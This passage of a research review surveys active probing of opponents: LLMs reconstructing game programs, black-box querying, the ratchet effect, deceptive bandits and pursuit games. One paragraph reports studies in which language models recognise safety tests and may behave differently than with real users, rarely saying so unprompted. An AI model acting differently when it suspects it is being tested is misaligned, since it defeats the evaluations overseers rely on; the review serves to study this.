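Another result suggests that the learners often lacked understanding rather than data. In one condition, they received no match records, only GPT-5.4-mini's written summaries of how the target seemed to behave. For most games, this worked worse than reading the records. But in Halite, where one action can involve hundreds of cells, all four models did better with the summaries than with records and probes together. GPT-5's distance was 0.20 with summaries and 0.31 with records and probes.

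### Good probes, poor probes and wasted steps

For a probe to be useful, the learner has to notice what it doesn't know, think of an opponent that would reveal it, write that opponent without bugs, and then revise its own program based on the result. A failure at any step can make the probe worthless.

Rahmani and colleagues found that the design of the probes mattered more than their number. GPT-5 wrote opponents that stayed alive to test particular rules, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted one that stood still or did nothing. A motionless opponent can be useful for showing what the target does when nobody interferes. But it cannot show how the target reacts to a threat, and submitting it repeatedly produces much the same match each time.

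Some probes failed to run, with the highest overall failure rates for Gemma 4 31B and Grok-4.1-fast and almost no failures for the GPT-5.5 models. Failure rates do not fully explain which models benefited from probing, since DeepSeek v4 Pro benefited most even though its probes were among those that failed most often in RoboCode.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that probes mainly help stronger models, but the evidence is limited because they tested only four models. The two that gained on average, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, also had the highest overall recovery. GPT-5 recovered more than DeepSeek overall but gained much less, perhaps because it was already accurate without probes and had less left to learn.

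It is less clear why probing made GPT-5.4-mini worse. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that probes can use up a weak model's budget without giving it any information. That explanation fits this model poorly, because it ran out of steps in at most 3% of rounds. The probes may instead have distracted it. Mistakes from matches against a strange opponent are added to the list the learner is trying to fix, and a model that edits its program to fit those matches may break rules that worked against ordinary opponents.

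Models had other problems that had little to do with probing:

- The busiest models used all 30 steps in about 70% of rounds, sometimes because they kept running an analysis script with the same bug.
- Depending on the model, between 16% and 55% of reconstructions ended up worse than an earlier version. Weaker models lost more ground in this way.
- Grok-4.1-fast submitted at least one program that failed in 44% of its runs, and GPT-oss-120b did so in 23%. For most other models the figure was below 10%.

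Recovery also fell, from 72% to 67%, when Rahmani and colleagues cleared GPT-5's conversation after each round and left it with only its own notes.

### Asking a black box directly

In an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025), models could send a hidden system almost any input and see the output, so they did not need to write an opponent. The hidden systems were short programs that turn a list of numbers into an output, rules for which strings of letters are valid, and an economic formula that determines which of two baskets of goods a consumer prefers.

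The main model was GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. A passive version received up to 100 randomly generated examples. An active version started with 10 examples and could then make up to 50 queries of its own.

The passive version of GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10 examples. A Bayesian algorithm that searched a suitable space of hypotheses kept improving with more examples, so the extra examples contained useful information. The active version also kept improving and did better than the passive one on all three kinds of system. It still did worse than the Bayesian algorithm.

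The model could have corrected some of the passive errors using the data it already had, without an experiment. One hidden program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o's answer was that the program sorted the list first and then returned the third-smallest number. The first example rules this out, because the list was 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 and the output was 5, while the third-smallest number is 51. Geng and colleagues call this overcomplication, and human reviewers classified 17 of 20 failures on such programs this way. With the economic formula, 16 of 20 failures came from overlooking, in which the model made too little use of the data it had.

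A query may help because it makes the model check its own hypothesis. To test this, Geng and colleagues borrowed a design from research on human learning. They recorded the queries and answers from the active version of GPT-4o, then gave them to another copy of GPT-4o as ordinary examples. The second copy did worse with the same data. Another model, Llama 3.3, learned little more from GPT-4o's queries than from random examples, and less than it learned from its own queries. Even for the Bayesian algorithm, GPT-4o's queries were generally no more informative than random data.

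The second copy also did not see the analysis that GPT-4o had written between its queries, so the benefit may not have come from making the queries. Writing such analysis clearly raised scores. Active learners that analysed the data before querying scored 34.7 on the string rules, compared with 24.1 for those that did not, and 50.8 compared with 43.4 on the list programs. A passive learner that had to state a hypothesis and check it against each new batch of examples might have closed part of the gap.

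The results for string rules also depend on the passive learner having seen only valid strings. For a rule that requires equal numbers of As and Bs followed by twice as many Cs, it might see AABBCCCC but would never learn that ABBCCCC is invalid. The active learner could submit that string and have it rejected. Part of the benefit of asking therefore came from a kind of evidence that the passive data lacked, much as in Shu and colleagues' grid world. A fairer comparison would have given the passive learner random examples of both valid and invalid strings.

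Intervention brought no gain on a fourth kind of system, a simple board game in which the model had to work out what counts as winning. For each query, the model set up a position, chose a move and, if it wished, predicted the result. Geng and colleagues think that composing such queries was too demanding. The board game resembles RevengeBench in this respect, even though the model could set up positions freely in the board game. The benefit of intervention depends more on the experimenter when good experiments take more work to build.

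Rahmani and colleagues did not repeat the test with recorded queries, such as by giving GPT-5.4-mini the matches that GPT-5's probes produced. That would show whether GPT-5.4-mini lacked good data or could not use it.

### Models that only watch

A model may also fail to recognise a strategy when the record makes it plain. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, had models watch 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and name both players' strategies from a list of 19. Each model saw at most the latest 50 rounds at a time. The table gives the share of rounds in which it named both players correctly:

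| Match-up | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One player always makes the same move, the other has fixed odds | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Both players have fixed odds | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| One player reacts to the other's last move | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

Random guesses would name both players correctly about 0.3% of the time, so no model did appreciably better than chance in the last match-up. The models mostly counted how often each player chose each move and looked for the closest match on the list. Such counts can identify a player that chooses moves with fixed odds, but they can't reliably identify one that responds to its opponent's previous move, because detecting that pattern requires comparing each move with the opponent's previous one.

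More data would not have helped much, because the record was already enough to identify the rule. If a player always follows the reactive rule, ten rounds are nearly conclusive, because a player choosing at random would fit it ten times in a row only once in about 59,000 attempts. A prober could make the pattern easier to spot by playing rock several times in a row and then switching to paper. Wang and Liu did not let the models play, so they did not test whether this would have helped.

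All three models are now old, and the test required them to name the strategy from a list. A model that could not name the strategy might still have predicted the next move fairly well.

### Using the recovered code

Reconstructing a program is useful to a rival mainly if it helps the rival beat that program. Rahmani and colleagues tested whether it does by running a tournament in which a language model wrote a program to play against a fixed target and could revise it over five rounds. Some challengers knew only the rules of the game, others also had a reconstruction of the target from the main experiment, and a third group had the target's source code.

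All five models won more often with the reconstruction than without it, and more often still with the real code. GPT-5 gained little, since it already did well knowing only the rules. For GPT-5 and its smaller version, the advantage of having the real code shrank from round to round, because the challengers that knew only the rules learned from their results. DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast improved little without the code, so the advantage lasted.

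Rahmani and colleagues also report that challengers gained most against the targets they had done worst against without information. The correlations between uninformed win rate and gain range from −0.41 to −0.81, but they are exaggerated because the gain is the informed win rate minus the uninformed one, so bad luck in the uninformed games makes the gain look larger. Two unrelated win rates with equal variance would produce a correlation of −0.71 even if the information were useless. The differences between models over the five rounds are better evidence that weaker challengers benefit more.

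The tournament used the five best-recovered targets in each of four games, so it measures the benefit of a good reconstruction rather than a typical one. The number of runs is also uncertain, because the main text reports 540, the appendix reports 720, and the design they describe would need 900. Every reconstruction given to a challenger came from a learner that was allowed to probe, so the tournament cannot show whether probing led to more wins than watching alone would have.

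The gap between the reconstruction and the real code need not be entirely due to errors in the copy, since a model may also fail to act on what it knows. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three openly available models in several games, including repeated games against an opponent that chose between two actions with fixed odds. They trained simple classifiers to read an estimate of those odds from the models' internal activity. (Researchers call these classifiers "probes" too, but they examine the learner itself and do nothing to the opponent.)

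These internal estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked. The models also used them poorly, since choosing the best action for the decoded estimate would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Putting the estimates into the prompt changed the models' choices but did not consistently improve their results. A better probe might give learners like these a more accurate estimate of the opponent without helping them win many more games.

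## Targets that learn, hide or probe back

Most research on active probing assumes that the target has a fixed policy and does nothing to mislead the learner. But a target that learns from the interaction may have changed its policy by the time the learner uses the results. A target also has a reason to give misleading answers if it expects them to be used against it.

### When a probe changes the target

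A target that learns may still have a fixed learning rule, which determines how it changes its behaviour after each experience. A probing agent that knows this rule can predict how the target will change, including in response to the probing agent's own actions.

Spinelli's (2020) master's thesis from Milan, *Opponent Identification in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes a learner that picks out the target's learning rule from a list. One test used Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ.

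Suppose the target wants to match the learner's coin and shows heads half the time. It moves towards whichever side has paid better, and the learner wants to know whether it does so slowly or quickly. If the learner also shows heads half the time, both sides pay the target equally, so it keeps showing heads half the time under either rule. If the learner shows heads every time, the slow rule might raise the target's share of heads to 60% and the fast one to 70%, so the learner can tell the rules apart only by changing how the target plays.

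Spinelli's learner knows the target's initial policy and rewards, so it can calculate the policy that each candidate rule would have produced by now. After every 250 games, it checks how well these policies predict the target's moves and discards any rule that fits far worse than the best one. It then looks for the strategy that would make the policies produced by two of the remaining rules differ as much as possible. This requires planning two steps ahead, because the games already played determine the target's next policy.

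In Matching Pennies with seven candidate rules, planned probing was much faster than the alternative method and could separate rules that the alternative left undecided. The two methods did about equally well in a gridworld, where Spinelli suggests good probes were harder to find.

In the alternative method, which the thesis calls passive, the learner played a new random strategy at every step. This is random probing, and it made the target react to a wide variety of play. A learner that kept to one strategy might have done much worse, but Spinelli did not test this.

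Identifying the target's rule also helped the learner earn reward. In another Matching Pennies test, the learner spent ten steps on identification and then played the best response to the policy it predicted. Its average reward rose until the target settled on an even mix of heads and tails, which no opponent can exploit.

A learner can also estimate a target's reactions without a list of rules. In *Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games*, 't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré (2005) built such a learner and tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player scored 0.35 if both cooperated and 0.1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player scored 0.5 and the other scored 0.

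The learner estimates the opponent's policy separately for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It compares each estimate with its value ten rounds earlier and assumes the trend will continue. For example, if the estimated chance of cooperation after mutual cooperation has risen from 0.70 to 0.72 over those ten rounds, the learner expects 0.722 in the next round. It uses these forecasts to look four rounds ahead before adjusting its own policy.

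Two copies of this learner reached steady cooperation when they played each other, while two copies of a version without the forecasts ended up defecting. The second pair could work out that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher reward, but not that the cooperator would then stop cooperating.

The learner explored only through occasional random moves, so this comparison measures the value of predicting reactions, not of planned probing. The forecast is also a fairly crude model of a reaction, because it extends a trend without checking whether the opponent would have changed the same way whatever the learner did.

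### Hiding a type to keep better terms

Factory workers knew why a target might hide from a prober long before economists modelled it. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a 1931 account of a tyre factory that paid its workers by the piece. When workers in one department raised their earnings to $12 a day, the factory cut the rate. After that they were careful to earn no more than $7 a day, although they could have produced much more.

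Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for cases where capable people hold back because good performance today leads to tougher terms tomorrow. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) gave an early formal model. In it, firms produce too little because a central planner will use their results to set more demanding schedules and cannot commit to how it will revise them.

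Charness and colleagues tested the effect with a two-period game in which a worker rents a food stand from a firm. A third of the workers have high talent, but the firm does not know which ones. In the first period the fee is always 15. The second period lasts twice as long, and the firm can charge either 30 or 66. A high-talent worker can expect these earnings:

| First-period output | First period | Second period | Total |
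|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High, which reveals the worker's talent | 35 | 34 | 69 |
| Low, which hides it | 22.5 | 70 | 92.5 |

The second-period earnings differ because the firm responds to what it has learned. It charges 66 if it knows the worker has high talent. If it doesn't know the worker's talent, it charges 30, because low-talent workers would refuse the higher fee and the firm would collect only 66/3 = 22 on average. A high-talent worker who hides therefore loses 12.5 points at first but pays 36 less later.

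Fourteen students played the high-talent workers, other students played the firms, and computer programs played the low-talent workers. The high-talent workers chose low output 4% of the time when the game had one period and 61% when it had two. They had good reason to choose it in the two-period game, because firms charged the high fee after 92.5% of high outputs.

A firm that uses first-period output as a probe learns little from such workers. If they hid their talent at the one-period rate, low output would lower the probability that a worker has high talent from 33% to 2%. At the two-period rate, low output lowers it only to 23%. Repeating the probe would not help much, because nine of the 14 students hid their talent nearly every time.

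Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, prove a stronger result for a regulator and a firm whose efficiency can take any value within a range. The regulator pays the firm according to its costs, then updates the terms for a second period. No first-period payment scheme can lead every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

To see why, suppose such a scheme existed. A firm could then imitate one that is slightly less efficient. It would lose very little in the first period, because a small move away from the best choice has little effect on profit. In the second period, the regulator would underestimate the firm's efficiency and leave it a profit it would not otherwise have had. If the difference in efficiency is x, the loss is roughly proportional to x² and the gain to x, so imitation is profitable when x is small enough. No probe can avoid this problem while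 the regulator remains free to use what it learns. Rangers might face a similar problem if poachers expected them to learn. The poachers could visit poor areas for a while to draw patrols away from good ones.

Safety tests of language models are also probes, and a model that recognises one may behave differently than it does with real users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (September 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. For a randomly chosen pair with one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time (chance is 50%). Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised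 tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Testers who rely on such remarks could therefore miss most cases. Recognising a test need not change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

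### Steering what the learner learns

An opponent can also mislead a learner by taking advantage of how it explores. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) analyses two players who each try to lower their own costs. In every round, the learner makes a small random change to its action and uses the resulting cost to estimate which direction would lower its cost. It is probing its own costs rather than the opponent's policy, but any learner that assumes its test caused whatever followed could have the same weakness.

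The opponent receives a noisy signal of each random change in the learner's action before the players learn their costs, and adjusts its own action in response. Suppose the learner's cost falls by 1 when the learner raises its action by one unit, and rises by 2 when the opponent raises its action by one unit. Whenever the learner tries a one-unit rise, the opponent raises its own action by half a unit. This adds back the 1 that the learner saved, so the learner concludes that the rise is not worth making.

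If each action is a single number, the learner's average estimate of how its cost changes with its action is approximately

∂J/∂x + cΓ ∂J/∂y.

Here J is the learner's cost, x its action and y the opponent's action. c measures how strongly the opponent responds to the signal, and Γ measures how closely the signal follows the learner's random changes on average. The second term is an error that more data or smaller tests do not remove, so the learner settles on the wrong action. Tang and colleagues prove this for games with a single, well-behaved equilibrium, as long as the opponent does not respond too strongly to the signal.

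In their simulation, the players share two resources, and the opponent intercepts the signal in 75% of rounds. The learner's demand falls from 0.67 to 0.48 for one resource and from 2 to 1.44 for the other. This lowers the opponent's cost by about 1.15 and, according to the cost formula, raises the learner's by about 0.8. The opponent never tampers with the learner's cost measurements, which are all accurate, but the learner misinterprets what caused them.

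### When both sides look for information

A rival may also be trying to learn about the learner. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated chase between two drones with forward-facing cameras. The pursuer tries to stay close to a slightly faster evader. Neither drone can reliably locate the other outside its own field of view, so either may have to turn away from its best course to look for the other.

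An active planner prepares different responses to what it might see later, while a passive one plans using only what it has already seen. The active planner gets no separate reward for information, so it turns to look only if that should improve its position in the chase. The table gives the pursuer's average cost over 20 trials, with standard errors. A lower cost means that the pursuer stayed closer:

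| | Passive pursuer | Active pursuer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passive evader | 12.58 ± 1.44 | 9.97 ± 1.19 |
| Active evader | 13.97 ± 1.92 | 12.98 ± 1.18 |

Active planning lowered the pursuer's cost by 2.61 against a passive evader but only by 0.99 against an active one. When both drones planned actively, the cost was close to what it was when both were passive. This suggests that the two sides' efforts largely cancel out, but the results are too noisy to establish it. The difference of 0.99 has a standard error of about 2.3, and the difference of 2.61 is only 1.4 times its standard error. Krusniak and colleagues describe several differences in this game as statistically significant, but if the trials are independent, none of the gains from active planning in the table reaches two standard errors.

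Active planning had a clearer benefit in a warehouse where only one of two robots was looking for information. That robot had to work around the other, which headed for the nearest task, and it could visit a station to get a more accurate reading of the other's position. Planning for these readings lowered its cost from −0.02 to −1.76, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. In a version of the chase with obstacles, active planning made the evader do slightly worse against both kinds of pursuer. Krusniak and colleagues think the evader's short memory could not support a good hiding strategy.

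Each drone in the chase knows the other's goal but not its position. It also has to predict the other's next move, which depends on what the other has seen.

Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) studied hidden intentions more directly in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. Their evader can see the pursuer but does not know the cost function that determines how the pursuer chases. An evader that looked for information estimated this function more accurately than one that only fled or one that moved at random.

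Palafox and colleagues found that, in one of their two pursuit games, fleeing produced better estimates than moving randomly. They suggest that fleeing already took the evader into informative situations, which gave this passive learner fairly varied data. The pursuer followed a fixed rule and did not probe back, so neither study tested two players that were both trying to learn what the other wanted.

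### Disguise, promises and better models

A prober can try to make its tests look ordinary. Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot, which probed by doing chores that suited many recipes, suggests that such tests can still be informative. The best evidence that concealment protects a learner comes from Tang and colleagues' simulation, where three changes each brought learning back to roughly its normal result:

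- The signal reached the opponent one round late.
- The learner secretly reversed its random change half the time, after the signal had leaked.
- The learner drew a new random change after the leak.

All three work because the opponent no longer knows what the learner is testing in the current round. A leader that announces its policy before the follower acts, as the rangers did, cannot hide its tests this way. Disguise would not help the firm with the food stand either, because ordinary work reveals a worker's talent. Workers therefore have a reason to hold back whether or not the firm is deliberately testing them.

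Such a target may answer honestly only if the prober limits how it will use the answer. Suppose the firm could commit to charging no more than 42.5 in the second period after high output. A high-talent worker who revealed their talent would then earn at least 35 + 57.5 = 92.5, as much as they would earn by hiding it. The firm could collect up to 12.5 more than the low fee. But once it knew the worker's type, it would be tempted to charge 66, so an informal promise might not be enough.

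The evidence for binding promises is mainly theoretical. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator's best commitment is to offer the same terms in both periods, whatever the firm reveals in the first. This removes the ratchet effect, but the regulator can't use what it learns to set better terms later. Laffont and Tirole cite work by Baron and Besanko on a weaker commitment, in which the regulator promises only to treat the firm fairly in the second period. Firms of different types can then reveal themselves in the first.

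Competition can have a similar effect without a promise. When Charness and colleagues let each worker choose between two firms, high-talent workers chose high output in all 180 cases, since a worker facing a high fee could take the other firm's offer. When each firm could choose between two workers, high-talent workers chose high output 88% of the time. A worker who hid might not be rehired, and would then get no benefit from the low fee. These results suggest that a target has less reason to hide if it can leave, or if it may not meet the prober again.

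The learners built by Spinelli and by 't Hoen and colleagues also model how the target reacts. Both had favourable conditions. Spinelli's list of possible learning rules included the true one, and 't Hoen and colleagues' learner reached full cooperation only with a copy of itself. When that learner played M-Qubed, an algorithm that switches between two ways of playing, the two often took turns defecting, for an average of 0.25 a round, which was better than mutual defection but worse than cooperation. 't Hoen and colleagues think their straight-line forecasts could not capture sudden switches.

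Even with an accurate model of the target, an observer may not be able to recover what the target hides. A firm that knows how often high-talent workers hold back can calculate that 23% of low-output workers have high talent, but it cannot tell which ones.
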